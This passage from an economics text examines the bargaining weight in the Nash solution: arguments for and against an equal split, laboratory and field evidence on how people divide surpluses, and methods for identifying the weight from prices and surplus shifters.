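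Rasmusen proves the result for a much wider class of cases, but the proof assumes that the players have the same utility function and that their toughness has the same effects. He also gives an example in which one player is better at being tough without making the deal fail. The parameter θ measures the seller's advantage and equals the seller's share of the surplus. In one version, raising θ from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the probability of failure from 60% to 72%. The seller's average gain on the machine rises only from 12 to about 13, while the buyer's falls from 12 to about 3. Both players are rational and fully informed, yet one bargains more skilfully. Nash could reply that the game's description now includes this skill, as he required, but a modeller who leaves it out can't use Nash's argument to justify one-half.

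In another game, which Anbarci and Sun adapted from one by Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson, the equal weights depend on using the same number, p, for two quantities. The seller proposes a division, and the buyer replies with a counter-proposal and a probability p that the talks continue. If they continue, the seller chooses between the counter-proposal and the original proposal scaled down to a fraction p. Anbarci and Sun point out that the probability and the fraction need not be the same.

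Suppose the fraction is p^γ instead, and the seller first asks for a share s of the surplus. The buyer has to offer the seller p^γ s, and so chooses p to maximise p(1 − p^γ s). If s is more than 1/(1 + γ), the buyer chooses a p below one and offers the seller 1/(1 + γ). Otherwise, the buyer sets p to one and the seller gets s for certain. The seller's best opening demand is therefore 1/(1 + γ), which is one-half when γ = 1, one-third when γ = 2 and two-thirds when γ = 1/2.

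Equal patience is an assumption of the same kind. It may be reasonable for two large firms that borrow at similar rates, but much less so when one side is a start-up with three months' cash.

Still, these games show that one-half can arise without any concern for fairness, and that a difference between the parties need not move the split far. Rasmusen also studies a repeated version of his model, in which a failed round causes only delay. In that version, a player with a discount rate of 10% per round gets 44% of the surplus against a player with a rate of 5%, compared with one-third in Rubinstein's limit. One-half is therefore a reasonable approximation for two parties known to be similar, although its accuracy depends on the game.

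### Discipline

Some economists prefer a fixed weight because a free one makes the theory too easy to fit. Anbarci and Sun note that the axioms of Harsanyi and Selten and of Kalai, which leave β open, in effect require only that an agreement be efficient and leave both parties better off than disagreement. In the machine trade, any price p between 40 and 100 fits the theory if the analyst sets β to (p − 40)/60. For example, β is 0.83 for a price of 90 and 0.08 for a price of 45. With the weight fixed at one-half, the theory predicts a price of 70, and a single sale at a different price could contradict it.

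That test works only if the analyst knows both the cost and the buyer's value. Often the analyst knows only one and infers the other from the price, so a wrong assumed weight makes the inferred cost or value wrong too. Suppose the true weight is 0.3 and the machine sells for 58. An analyst who knows the buyer's value but not the seller's cost, and who sets β to one-half, will infer a cost of 16 instead of 40. The model fits the price exactly, but it gives a seller's profit of 42 instead of 18.

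This error leads the analyst to mispredict the effects of a tax. If the government taxes the seller 30 per machine, the price will rise to 79, but the analyst will predict 73. A tax of 70 will stop trade, because the seller's total cost of 110 will exceed the buyer's value. The analyst will instead expect trade to continue at a price of 93.

The argument for discipline is an argument against giving every negotiation its own weight. Suppose three machines cost 40, 50 and 60 to make, and each is worth 100 to its buyer. If the first sells for 58, its seller's weight is 0.3. Applying that weight to the others gives prices of 65 and 72, compared with 75 and 80 under a weight of one-half. Either sale could contradict the common weight, so once the first sale has determined it, 0.3 is just as testable as one-half. The analyst does need a reason to think that the three sellers have the same weight.

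### Ignorance

Now suppose the analyst knows the cost and the value but nothing about the two parties. The analyst has no reason to favour either side, so swapping the labels "party 1" and "party 2" shouldn't change the answer, and one-half is the only single number that meets this requirement. One-half also limits the largest possible error. The price it predicts, 70, can be wrong by at most 30, while a prediction of 85 could be wrong by 45. If the analyst considers all weights from zero to one equally likely, the average price is also 70.

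This is a good argument for one-half as an estimate of an average price if the analyst knows the parties only by arbitrary labels such as "party 1" and "party 2". But analysts usually know which party is the hospital and which is the insurer, how large each is, and perhaps how past negotiations went, so the two parties are not interchangeable to them.

Not knowing which side is stronger isn't evidence that the two are equally strong. Suppose sellers would accept as little as 40 for a machine and buyers would pay up to 100. If half of sellers have a weight of 0.2 and half have a weight of 0.8, the average weight is one-half, but machines sell for 52 or 88, never for the 70 that a weight of one-half implies.

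The difference matters most when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose the seller has to spend 25 on a special tool before meeting the buyer and cannot recover the money if the talks fail. The seller will buy the tool only if 60β is more than 25, which means β must exceed 0.42. A model with β = 1/2 predicts that every seller will buy it. If all weights are equally likely, the average is still 1/2, but only 58% of sellers will buy it. If the tool costs 35, the model predicts that nobody will buy it, while 42% would.

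Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, show how to use a range of weights instead of a single one. They note that bargaining power in real negotiations can be hard to reduce to a single objective. One of their solutions uses a set of weights and discards an agreement only if another has a larger Nash product at every weight in the set. If the seller's weight may be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, this solution discards a price of 50 because 58 has a larger Nash product at all of those weights. It keeps both 60 and 75, because 60 has the larger product at lower weights and 75 has the larger product at higher ones. In total, it keeps every price from 58 to 82.

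Another version allows for a margin of error without using a set of weights. One efficient agreement beats another only if its Nash product is larger by more than a given proportion. In the machine trade, the largest product is 900, at a price of 70. If the proportion is 12.5%, no other price beats a price between 60 and 80, because every price in that range has a product of at least 800.

Nakada and Nakamura prove that if a solution of this kind treats the parties alike, it always selects the symmetric Nash agreement but may select others too. An analyst who knows nothing about the parties therefore has reason to include one-half in the range of weights, but not to exclude other weights. Without such knowledge, every weight from zero to one is possible, and so is every price between 40 and 100. To narrow the prices to 58–82, the analyst needs some evidence about the parties.

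### Fairness

Nash's 1950 paper describes the solution both as what two rational people should expect to gain, which is a prediction, and as a "fair bargain", which can be a recommendation. *Two-Person Bargaining*, an experimental test of Nash's axioms, calls symmetry the "fairness" axiom. It describes the axiom as hard to dispute in the abstract but hard to demonstrate in actual bargaining, where differences in ability and initial power obscure it.

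A mediator who recommends a price of 70 for the machine needs to defend an equal division of the gains, and can do so even if the seller could have got 85. A bank deciding whether to lend to the seller needs to know the price the seller will actually get. The mediator's argument helps the bank only if the parties follow the mediator's advice or share that idea of fairness.

Usher (2010), in *Three Papers on Bargaining*, examines whether a shared sense of fairness can explain bargains. An equal split is easy to recognise, and people can use it without knowing each other's utilities. A custom of dividing gains two to one would first need a rule for who gets the larger share. If everyone expects an equal split, each person has a reason to propose one.

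But the same custom would encourage people to invent disputes. In Usher's example, someone falsely claims a third of a neighbour's land and settles for half of that, a sixth of the land. Splitting the difference is fair only if the parties already agree about what belongs to whom. Usher also points out that people who accept an equal split because it is fair are not acting purely out of self-interest, whereas economists usually want a bargaining model to explain self-interested behaviour. If both sides were sure to accept such a split, they would have nothing to bargain about.

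People can agree to split the gains equally and still argue about how large the gains are. For example, if the buyer values a machine at 100, a seller who claims that it cost 60 to make is asking for a price of 80 under an equal split. If fairness norms govern the division, one-half could be a good prediction, but only evidence from actual bargaining can show how often they govern it.

Equal weights can also produce a division that few people would call fair. Suppose one person has an income of 10, another has an income of 100, and they have 60 to share. Each person's utility is the logarithm of their total income, and if they fail to agree, they keep only their existing incomes. The symmetric Nash solution gives the poorer person about 24 and the richer one about 36. The poorer person values the first few units so highly that a small gain greatly increases the Nash product. Anyone who defends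 one-half as fair has to say whether they mean equal weights, equal gains in money or equal final incomes.

### The case for unequal weights

Patience, response times, control over offers and beliefs about breakdown can all affect the weight. It will be exactly one-half only if the parties are alike in all these respects or their differences cancel out. An analyst who estimates the weight may still find that it is close to one-half, but could also find a value such as 0.3, which fixing the weight in advance would hide.

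The main objection is that an unexplained weight only names whatever the model can't explain. Rasmusen notes that economists use "bargaining power" for the percentage of the surplus a party gets. In his example, a clearly negligent driver causes $100,000 of damage, and a trial would cost each side $10,000 in legal fees. The driver would pay up to $110,000 to avoid the trial, and the victim would accept anything above $90,000. If they settle for $92,000, the driver gets $18,000 of the $20,000 surplus and so has a weight of 0.9, despite having a hopeless case. Because this weight is calculated from the settlement, it can't explain why the settlement was low.

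Anbarci and Sun offer their game as a simple way for modellers to support unequal weights without giving the parties different discount rates. But the exponent γ in that game has no obvious counterpart in a real negotiation. Unless the modeller can say what γ measures, choosing its value is as arbitrary as choosing the weight directly.

The objection also applies to one-half, because a modeller who uses it without checking that the parties are similar has not explained the division either. A weight is informative if it predicts something beyond the agreement it came from. If the driver's insurer gets about 90% of the surplus in hundreds of later settlements, the weight describes a stable feature of how that insurer bargains, even if nobody knows the cause. But if the weight has to be changed to fit every case, it doesn't help the analyst predict the next one.

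### Ranges and observable weights

A modeller who cannot estimate the weight can start from one-half and check whether other values change the conclusion. For the seller who needs a tool that costs 25, the investment pays at any weight above 0.42. Reporting this threshold lets readers who think sellers have a lower weight reject the prediction that the seller will buy the tool.

He and colleagues make this kind of comparison for only two sets of weights. In their model, Zurich and Winterthur set aside part of their transport budgets for joint projects and then share the gains. If they fail to agree, each spends its full budget alone. Under equal weights and full sharing, Winterthur does at least 99% better than it would alone once both cities set aside more than 37% of their budgets, and at least 206% better once they set aside more than 70%.

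The alternative ties each city's weight to its share of the pooled money, because He and colleagues expect larger contributors to have more influence. Zurich's budget is ten times Winterthur's, so when both set aside the same percentage, Winterthur's weight is 1/11, or 0.09. The guaranteed improvements are then only 6% and 26%. The weights also affect how much Winterthur would want to cooperate. If the cities raise the percentage from 47% to 80%, Zurich's improvement rises from 59% to 61%, but Winterthur's falls from 42% to 35%. He and colleagues find no such conflict under equal weights when both cities share all the gains.

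Equal weights don't protect Winterthur if Zurich keeps the gains that arise on its own network and shares only those from Winterthur's. Then, raising the percentage from 33% to 80% reduces Winterthur's improvement from 12% to 3%. A sensitivity analysis that varies only the weight would not show this, because the amount the cities agree to share has changed.

Tying the weight to something observable stops the modeller from choosing whatever value fits best, but the modeller still has to choose what to observe. The figures that He and colleagues report for the two cities would support several different weights for Winterthur:

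| Basis for the weight | Zurich compared with Winterthur | Winterthur's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Transport budget | 10 to 1 | 0.09 |
| Daily passengers | About 10 to 1 | 0.09 |
| Population | About 3 to 1 | 0.25 |
| Nodes in the transport network | 53 to 29 | 0.35 |
| Equal weights | – | 0.50 |

He and colleagues acknowledge that influence can also come from a network's central position or from politics. As a check, they based the weights on network size instead of financial contributions in a two-region model of Sioux Falls, a standard test case in transport research. Under both rules, the second region's improvement declined once it set aside 75% of its budget. This makes the general pattern more credible, but it doesn't show which rule gives the right weight.

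Financial contribution has two further problems as a measure of bargaining strength. First, a larger budget already raises Zurich's disagreement payoff by improving what it can achieve alone, so using the budget to set the weight as well may count the same advantage twice. He and colleagues note that the budget affects both the disagreement payoff and the weight, but a modeller would need separate evidence of the effect on the weight. Second, the cities choose their contributions. If a larger contribution earns a city a larger weight, the city may contribute more just to get a better share of the gains. He and colleagues treat the contributions as fixed and leave that choice to later research.

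## Do people split the surplus equally?

To tell whether people split the surplus equally, an observer has to know how large it is, but outside the laboratory the parties usually keep their costs and values private. In an experiment, the researcher decides how much money is at stake and knows what each person will get if the talks fail.

Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position*, had 176 people at the University of Aberdeen bargain in pairs over £10. Before bargaining, each person spent five minutes converting the letters of words into numbers, and each completed word added 15p to their disagreement payoff. Some people got shorter words than others, so the disagreement payoffs within a pair usually differed. The higher payoff averaged about £4.30 and the lower about £2.60. Both people in a pair knew both payoffs.

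About half of the participants bargained freely for two minutes, exchanging offers on a screen but no messages. The rest played a demand game, in which each player made one demand at the same time as the other, as in Schelling's midnight example. If the demands added up to more than £10, the players got only their disagreement payoffs.

If the disagreement payoffs are £4 and £2, the surplus is £4, and splitting it equally gives £6 and £4. Under this rule, raising a person's own disagreement payoff by £1 raises what they get by 50p, and raising the other person's by £1 lowers it by 50p. Anbarci and Feltovich added the sizes of the two responses together, so an equal split of the surplus implies a combined response of 1. The agreements gave these estimates:

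| | Demand game | Free bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Neither disagreement payoff above £5 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| One disagreement payoff above £5 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

All four estimates are below 1, but the 95% confidence interval for 0.87 runs from 0.72 to 1.02, so the response in that case could be full or three-quarters.

The response seems to be weak mainly because people are drawn to £5 each. When neither person had a disagreement payoff above £5, 42% of agreements in free bargaining and 54% in the demand game split the whole £10 equally. When one person had a disagreement payoff above £5, that person would have lost money by agreeing to an equal split, and the figures dropped to 8% and 5%.

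An equal split can attract people because it stands out, not only because it is generous. Anbarci and Feltovich describe an experiment by Güth and colleagues in which one person made a take-it-or-leave-it demand for either 85% of the money or one alternative share. People chose 85% much less often when the alternative was 50% than when it was 45% or 55%. Generosity alone should not make 50% more attractive than both 45% and 55%.

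In an older experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, people bargained face to face, and many agreed to equal splits that left one of them worse off than no deal. If one person can get 79% of the money without an agreement and the other can get nothing, an agreement creates a surplus of 21% of the money, but the first person loses 29% by accepting half. That person's bargaining weight would have to be about −1.4, and the Nash solution does not allow negative weights. The lack of anonymity may explain this result, since the two people also had to sign a record of their agreement together.

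### A weak response can look like an unequal weight

An analyst who knew the disagreement payoffs in one of these agreements could always calculate a weight from it. If people with £4 and £2 to fall back on agree on £5 each, the person with £4 gains £1 of a £4 surplus, which implies a weight of 0.25. With disagreement payoffs of £4 and zero, the same agreement implies a weight of 0.17, and with £3 each it implies one-half. The people split the £10 equally in all three cases, but the calculated weight changes with their disagreement payoffs.

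Less extreme behaviour causes the same problem. In free bargaining, a combined response of 0.68 is consistent with a response of 0.34 to each disagreement payoff. If evenly matched people split the money equally, a person whose disagreement payoff is £4, facing someone whose payoff is £2, will then get £5 + 0.34 × £2 = £5.68. They gain £1.68 of the £4 surplus, which implies a weight of 0.42. The same calculation for the demand game gives 0.31. Both sides were giving the disagreement payoffs too little influence, but an analyst might conclude from these weights that the better-placed people were worse bargainers.

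Changing the weight doesn't fix the model. With a weight of β, a person gets

d₁ + β(10 − d₁ − d₂) = 10β + (1 − β)d₁ − βd₂.

A fixed weight β implies responses of 1 − β and β to the two disagreement payoffs, which add up to 1 for any β. A combined response of 0.68 is therefore inconsistent with every fixed weight, not just one-half. Anbarci and Feltovich note that the usual forms of risk aversion don't explain the result either, because they imply a combined response of at least 1.

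The mistake matters when disagreement payoffs change. A model with a weight of 0.42 fits the £5.68 agreement exactly, but it predicts that this person will get 58p more if their disagreement payoff rises by £1, while the measured response implies only 34p. An analyst can detect the problem only by comparing agreements with different disagreement payoffs.

### Entrepreneurs and investors

Kagan, Hyndman and Qi (*Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining*, 2026) estimated a bargaining weight instead of assuming one. They recruited 290 people at a US university and randomly assigned them to be entrepreneurs or investors. In the simplest version, one investor has 200 units of money. If the investor puts it into the business, the business has a 20% chance of being worth 2,200 and is otherwise worth 200, so its expected value is 600. Without a deal, the investor keeps the 200 and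 the entrepreneur gets nothing.

The surplus is therefore 400. With equal weights, each side gains 200, so the investor would own two-thirds of the business and the entrepreneur one-third. But the entrepreneurs who reached a deal kept 43.3% on average. The best-fitting weight for the investor is 0.355, so the entrepreneur, who is selling part of the business, has a β of 0.645. Using these weights instead of one-half reduces the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the model and the data, from 0.055 to 0.040.

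Random assignment makes it unlikely that the entrepreneurs were simply better negotiators. Kagan and colleagues suggest that people were drawn to equal ownership. A 50–50 division of the business gives each side an expected 300, but the investor gives up 200. The investor therefore gains 100 and the entrepreneur gains 300, so an analyst would calculate an investor weight of 0.25. The average agreement was between equal ownership and an equal split of the surplus.

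A second type of contract supports this explanation. The investor gets the 200 back before the entrepreneur receives anything, so the entrepreneur earns nothing if the business fails. With equal weights, the entrepreneur's ownership share should rise from 33% to 45% to make up for this. But entrepreneurs kept about 43% under both contracts, which was worth about 260 to them under the ordinary contract and 189 under the second. These averages imply that the investor's weight rose from 0.35 to 0.53.

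The two sides also disagreed about what was fair. Kagan and colleagues asked everyone what share a neutral arbitrator would give the entrepreneur. Across all versions of the experiment, the investors' average answer was 39% and the entrepreneurs' was 52%.

### A weight at its limit

In another version, the entrepreneur bargains separately with two investors who have 100 each. Kagan and colleagues modelled these talks with Nash-in-Nash, in which the terms of one deal stay the same if the other fails. With equal weights, each investor should get 26.7% of the business, leaving the entrepreneur with 46.7%, worth 280. If one investor drops out, the expected value of the business falls to 300, but the entrepreneur keeps 73.3% of it, worth 220. The entrepreneur therefore gains 60 from each deal, and so does each investor, who invests 100 for a share worth 160.

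According to the model, having two investors should raise the entrepreneur's share from 33% to 47%. But entrepreneurs kept 34.8% when both invested, less than they kept with a single investor. An investor weight of 1.000 fits best, reducing the error from 0.102 to 0.066.

The weight of 1.000 is more likely to come from the model giving the entrepreneur too high a disagreement payoff than from the investors having all the bargaining strength. The participants were students from the same pool, again in randomly assigned roles, and the investor's weight was only 0.355 when there was one investor. In the model, the entrepreneur can threaten to rely on the other investor, which guarantees the entrepreneur a share of at least 33.3% even if the investors have all the weight.

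The problem is clearer in the sessions where Kagan and colleagues gave the entrepreneur 160 if both deals failed. Under the model, the entrepreneur gets at least 51.1% at any weight between zero and one, but entrepreneurs who attracted both investors kept only 34.4%. When the best-fitting weight is zero or one, the analyst should suspect the rest of the model before concluding that one side has all the bargaining power.

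Kagan and colleagues then assumed instead that if the talks with one investor fail, the talks with the other fail too. The best-fitting investor weight fell to 0.462 and the error to 0.045. The agreements were the same, so the change in the assumed disagreement payoff alone moved the weight from its limit to nearly one-half.

The new assumption fits better, but this doesn't show that the players expected both deals to fail together. They would usually have been wrong to expect that. In the sessions where the entrepreneur had nothing to fall back on, exactly one investor took part in 21% of the negotiations, and both deals failed in only 2%. The assumption may fit better for another reason, such as entrepreneurs not realising how much a second investor strengthened their position.

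### Patience and the right to make offers

Bargainers also respond less than theory predicts to conditions other than disagreement payoffs. In a 1993 experiment that Anbarci and Feltovich review, Kahn and Murnighan varied the discount factor, the risk of breakdown, the outside option, who moved first, and whether a player could end the talks. The results moved in the predicted direction, but by only 48% to 88% of the predicted amount, depending on the measure. An analyst who calculates β directly from two discount rates may therefore overstate how unequal the split will be.

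People may split the surplus equally partly because they find it hard to work out what the rules imply. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) studies groups of three who divide money by majority vote, so a proposer needs only one partner. In a one-round game, the partner in the weaker position is the person who would get 5% if the group failed to agree, but in a two-round game it is the person who would get 90%. A player has to work backward from the last round to see why. A proposer who can't do this may not know which partner would accept less, and an equal division avoids the problem.

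*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) varies patience directly, but uses AI language models as bargainers instead of people. Each model is given both sides' discount factors. In Rubinstein's game, a discount factor measures both how a player treats another round of offers and how much the player actually loses from the delay. These can differ in the experiment because a user can instruct a model to bargain more patiently than the user's own loss from waiting would justify. A weight calculated from the instructions would then reflect the user's strategy as well as their circumstances.

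### Meeting halfway

Outside the laboratory, researchers sometimes have a record of every offer even though they can't see the surplus. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, collected such records from seven settings and looked at where each new offer fell between the two offers before it. For example, if a seller asks 90 and a buyer offers 50, a new asking price of 70 is halfway.

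| Setting | Negotiations | Offers that were halfway | Increase in chance of acceptance, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars sold to dealers | 21,734 | 18% | 12 |
| Insurance injury claims | 74,356 | 4% | 22 |
| Spanish TV game show | 204 | 14% | 15 |
| Auto rickshaw rides in Jaipur | 2,058 | 19% | 6 (not significant) |
| Houses in Colorado | 176 | 8% | 16 (not significant) |
| Import tariffs, 1950–51 | 44,048 | 17% | 7 |
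| eBay | 6,976,776 | 12% | 8 |

The last column compares how often halfway offers were accepted with how often Keniston and colleagues would expect them to be, given the general relationship between concessions and acceptance. In most settings, the other side was more likely to accept a halfway offer than one slightly better for them. In the published version, *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining*, Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2024) also report that the other side was less likely to walk away after a halfway offer.

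Halfway offers were common, but they were a minority in every setting. Except in the housing data, people on average moved less than halfway toward the other side's last offer. Used-car sellers moved 18% of the way in their second counteroffer.

Even if everyone met halfway, they would not necessarily split the surplus equally. In the machine trade, only a price of 70 does that, and whether halving the gap leads to it depends on the offers:

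| Seller asks | Buyer offers | Halfway price | Seller's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50 | 70 | 50% |
| 95 | 75 | 85 | 75% |
| 70 | 50 | 60 | 33% |

The split also depends on when the two sides stop. If the seller asks 90, the buyer offers 50 and every later offer is halfway between the previous two, the next offers are 70, 60, 65 and 62.50. They approach 63.33, which is one-third of the first offer plus two-thirds of the second. A deal at 70 gives the seller half of the surplus, while a deal near 63.33 gives the seller about 39%.

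Keniston and colleagues suggest why people might nevertheless consider the midpoint fair. A buyer who has refused to pay 90 can plausibly claim that the machine is worth no more than 90 to them, and a seller who has refused 50 can claim that it cost at least 50. If each side accepts the other's claim, the largest possible surplus is 40, and a price of 70 divides it equally. The true surplus can be much larger, because neither side has revealed its real limit.

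Under this custom, a seller would gain by starting with a higher price, but only up to a point. Keniston and colleagues found that people were less likely to offer the midpoint when the first two offers were very far apart. In the injury claims, plaintiffs often opened with such large demands that meeting them halfway could have cost the insurer more than it expected to lose in court.

### One-half as a prediction

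The agreements people reached in the laboratory can be compared directly with those that equal weights predict. The predictions for the £10 experiment are approximate, because they use average disagreement payoffs that include pairs who failed to agree. The entrepreneurs' results cover only ordinary contracts with full investment.

| Whose share | Predicted with equal weights | Average agreement |
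|---|---|---|
| Better-placed person, free bargaining | 59% | 56% |
| Better-placed person, demand game | 59% | 51% |
| Entrepreneur, one investor, nothing to fall back on | 33% | 43% |
| Entrepreneur, one investor, 160 to fall back on | 47% | 48% |
| Entrepreneur, two investors, nothing to fall back on | 47% | 35% |
| Entrepreneur, two investors, 160 to fall back on | 57% | 34% |

For entrepreneurs with one investor and 160 to fall back on, an equal split of the surplus predicts the result very closely, and equal ownership, which predicts 50%, is almost as close. Cases where the two rules give clearly different predictions are more informative. In free bargaining over £10, the average is closer to an equal split of the surplus. With one investor and nothing to fall back on, it is slightly closer to equal ownership. An analyst who expects people to divide something equally therefore has to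 find out whether they are thinking about the surplus or about a more visible total, such as the ownership of a business.

Equal weights do worse at predicting the effect of a change. When Kagan and colleagues gave entrepreneurs 160 to fall back on, the model with one investor predicted that a successful deal would be worth 80 more to them, but it was worth only 30 more. With two investors, the model predicted an increase of 64, but the average value of a full deal fell from 209 to 206.

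## What data can reveal a weight?

Outside the laboratory, analysts often see a price without knowing the seller's cost or what the buyer would get without a deal. If the machine costs 40 and is worth 100, a price of 60 fits a seller's weight of 1/3 when the buyer has no alternative and 1/2 when the buyer's disagreement payoff is 20. Even if the analyst knows that the buyer has no alternative, an unknown cost leaves many possibilities:

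| Seller's cost | Seller's weight at a price of 60 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 0 |

A strong seller with low costs and a weak seller with high costs can charge the same price. Lee and colleagues describe this as "one equation and two unknowns". This is a problem of identification, which concerns whether the available data could in principle determine a single value. A thousand more sales at 60 wouldn't help, because each would add the same equation.

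### Changes in the surplus

A second price does help if something has changed the surplus by a known amount. When both parties are risk-neutral and neither has an alternative, the price is

w = βv + (1 − β)c,

where v is the buyer's value and c is the seller's cost. Suppose the price is 58 when v is 100, and it rises to 64 when v rises to 120. If β and c have stayed the same, subtracting the first equation from the second gives 6 = 20β, so β = 0.3. The first equation then becomes 58 = 30 + 0.7c, so c = 40.

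An analyst who set β to one-half would infer a cost of 16 from the first price and 8 from the second. The seller's cost is unlikely to halve just because the machine became more useful to the buyer, so the second price casts doubt on the assumed weight.

A variable that changes the surplus in this way is called a surplus shifter, and a cost can be one too. If a tax adds 10 to the seller's cost and the price rises by 7, then 1 − β is 0.7. An analyst with both kinds of shifter can also test the model, because the price's responses to value and cost must add up to one. The agreements in the £10 bargaining experiment failed a test of this kind.

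In real data, the weight usually varies from one negotiation to another. Lee and colleagues treat each weight as a common average plus a random difference. The analyst tries out a cost, calculates the weight it implies in every negotiation, and checks whether those weights are related to the shifter. For the two machine sales, the calculation gives:

| Cost tried | Weight when v = 100 | Weight when v = 120 |
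|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The weight falls with the buyer's value if the cost is 16 and rises with it if the cost is 50. The two are unrelated only if the cost is 40. With many negotiations, the analyst chooses the cost at which the weights are uncorrelated with the shifter and uses the average of those weights as the estimate of β. The analyst can instead give every pair the same weight and let the unobserved costs vary.

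When firms deal with many partners, the analyst can also reduce the number of values to estimate. Ten suppliers and ten retailers form 100 pairs, each with its own weight. The analyst can instead assume that each firm has a single strength, and that its weight in a pair is its strength divided by the sum of the two firms' strengths. This leaves 20 strengths to estimate. A supplier with strength 2 would have a weight of 2/3 against a retailer with strength 1.

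All of this requires the shifter to be unrelated to differences in the weight, and even a small violation can distort the estimate. Suppose the buyer's value rises from 100 to 120 because of an urgent order, and the urgency also raises the seller's weight from 0.30 to 0.35. The price then rises from 58 to 68. An analyst who attributes the whole increase of 10 to the rise of 20 in value infers a weight of 0.50 and a cost of 16. But 4 of that increase comes from the extra 0.05 of weight, which applies to the whole surplus of 80. Attributing that 4 to the rise in value adds 4/20, or 0.20, to the estimated weight.

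Lee and colleagues give an example from cable television, where Crawford and co-authors (2018) used advertising revenue as the shifter. A channel earns this revenue on each subscriber, so it works like a reduction in the channel's cost. If the channel's fee falls by a full dollar for each extra dollar of advertising, the distributor has all the weight. A smaller fall means the channel has some of it. The method assumes that channels with more advertising revenue are not systematically better or worse at bargaining. That could be wrong if, for example, large media groups are better at selling advertising and at negotiating fees.

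### Which prices and costs are known

A weight is easiest to recover when the analyst has estimated consumer demand and knows the wholesale price and both firms' costs. The analyst can then solve for each pair's weight (one equation per pair in a Nash-in-Nash model) and see whether it varies with, say, the retailer's size. If no weight between zero and one fits, the analyst has to reject the model or allow for errors in the data.

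Even then, the weight depends on when the retailer sets its shop price. In the earlier example, a manufacturer with a weight of 0.50 and a unit cost of 40 charged a wholesale price of 55, and the retailer then charged 77.5. If the firms instead negotiate the wholesale price at the same time as the retailer sets the shop price, the formula above applies with the shop price as v. The same prices then imply a weight of (55 − 40)/(77.5 − 40) = 0.40.

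The estimates differ because, if the shop price responds to the wholesale price, a higher wholesale price reduces sales, and the manufacturer needs a larger weight to obtain 55. Lee and colleagues note that researchers often assume simultaneous decisions to simplify the calculations. Neither assumption is completely accurate, because shop prices may stay fixed for months but eventually adjust.

If costs are unknown, changes in consumer demand can act as the shifter. Suppose the retailer sets its price second and customers buy a − r units at a shop price of r. The wholesale price is then

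w = c + β(a − c)/2.

If a rises from 100 to 120, the wholesale price rises by 10β, which is zero if the retailer has all the weight and 10 if the manufacturer does. The analyst can infer β from this price change only if the unit cost is constant. If the cost rises with output, higher demand can raise the wholesale price even when the retailer has all the weight. The analyst then needs changes in how sensitive customers are to price, not just in how much they buy.

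An analyst who doesn't know the wholesale price may be able to work it out from the shop price. With demand of 100 − r, a retailer maximises its profit by charging halfway between 100 and its unit cost. A shop price of 77.5 therefore implies a unit cost of 55, which is the wholesale price if the retailer has no other costs.

For television, the analyst can infer a channel's fee by comparing packages. If the prices of two packages imply that they cost the distributor 20 and 14, and they differ only by a sports channel, that channel's fee is 6. This method assumes that distributors set the most profitable price for each package. If a distributor instead kept prices low to attract broadband customers, the analyst would underestimate both the fees it pays and the channels' bargaining weight.

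Researchers can also learn from agreements when the payments are secret. An insurer that includes a hospital in its network must expect to earn at least as much with the hospital as without it, which limits how much the hospital can be charging. Lee and colleagues describe how Ho (2009) used such conditions to learn about hospital payments.

The weight is easier to infer when a contract has both a fixed fee and a price per unit. The two firms maximise their joint profit by setting the unit price equal to the manufacturer's cost, and divide it with the fixed fee. In the same example, the unit price would be 40, the shop price 70 and the joint profit 900. A fixed fee of 270 then implies a weight of 270/900 = 0.30 for the manufacturer. The analyst still needs the disagreement payoffs. If the retailer could earn 300 by selling something else, the surplus would be 600 and the same fee would imply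 a weight of 0.45.

### What the shares can show

The calculations so far assume that both parties are risk-neutral. *Learning From a Piece of Pie* (Chiappori, Donni and Komunjer, 2011) examines what an analyst could learn without knowing two people's utility functions or how well off they would be without a deal. The analyst sees how much they have to share, some facts about each person's circumstances, whether they agree and how much each gets.

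If the analyst can assume any disagreement payoffs, every division that wastes nothing fits the Nash solution. When the machine sells for 58, the analyst can assume that without a deal the seller would have gained 18 and the buyer 42. Then 58 is the only price both would accept, so the Nash solution must select it. If talks fail, the analyst can assume that the disagreement payoffs were too high for any deal. Any theory in which people refuse to accept less than their disagreement payoffs could be made to fit the data in the same way.

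To make the theory testable, Chiappori and colleagues add two restrictions. The amount to be shared must not affect what either person gets without a deal, and each person must have some characteristic that affects only their own payoffs. Two predictions follow:

- When there is more to share, both people get more.
- Suppose the buyer's alternative improves and the total grows just enough to leave the seller with the same amount as before. The growth needed can depend on the buyer's alternative and the amount the buyer gets, but not on the seller's alternative.

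Data that pass these tests still don't reveal the weight. Chiappori and colleagues prove that, under these restrictions, any pattern of sharing that fits the Nash solution with unequal weights also fits it with equal weights and different utility functions. In the tariff example, a risk-averse country with an equal weight got the same share as a risk-neutral one with a weight of one-third. The estimate of 0.3 for the seller of the machine therefore depends on assuming risk neutrality.

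A stronger restriction can separate the two explanations. Some variable must change what a person gets without a deal but not how much they value the money from a deal. Chiappori and colleagues prove that the analyst can then recover both utility functions and both disagreement payoffs, apart from the choice of units. The result also holds with unequal weights if the weights do not depend on that variable.

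Even for a risk-averse person, utility usually rises almost in a straight line over a tiny gain. People with equal weights should therefore split a tiny surplus almost equally, whatever their attitudes to risk. If they split it 30–70, unequal weights are the more likely explanation.

Failed negotiations are of little use here because they show only that there was nothing to gain. Pairs who barely agree are more informative because each person gets just enough to accept. The smallest total two people can agree to divide is the sum of the least each will accept, so an improvement in the seller's alternative should raise that total by the same amount whoever the buyer is. An analyst can test this prediction without seeing how anyone divided the money.

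### Bounds on the weight

Analysts can use what they know about costs to narrow the range of possible weights instead of looking for an exact one. The costs they infer can depend heavily on the bargaining model. Delaprez and Guignard (2026) found in *Merger Remedies and Bargaining Power in the Coffee Market* that costs in the French coffee market were about 16% lower when they modelled the dealings between manufacturers and retailers than when they did not.

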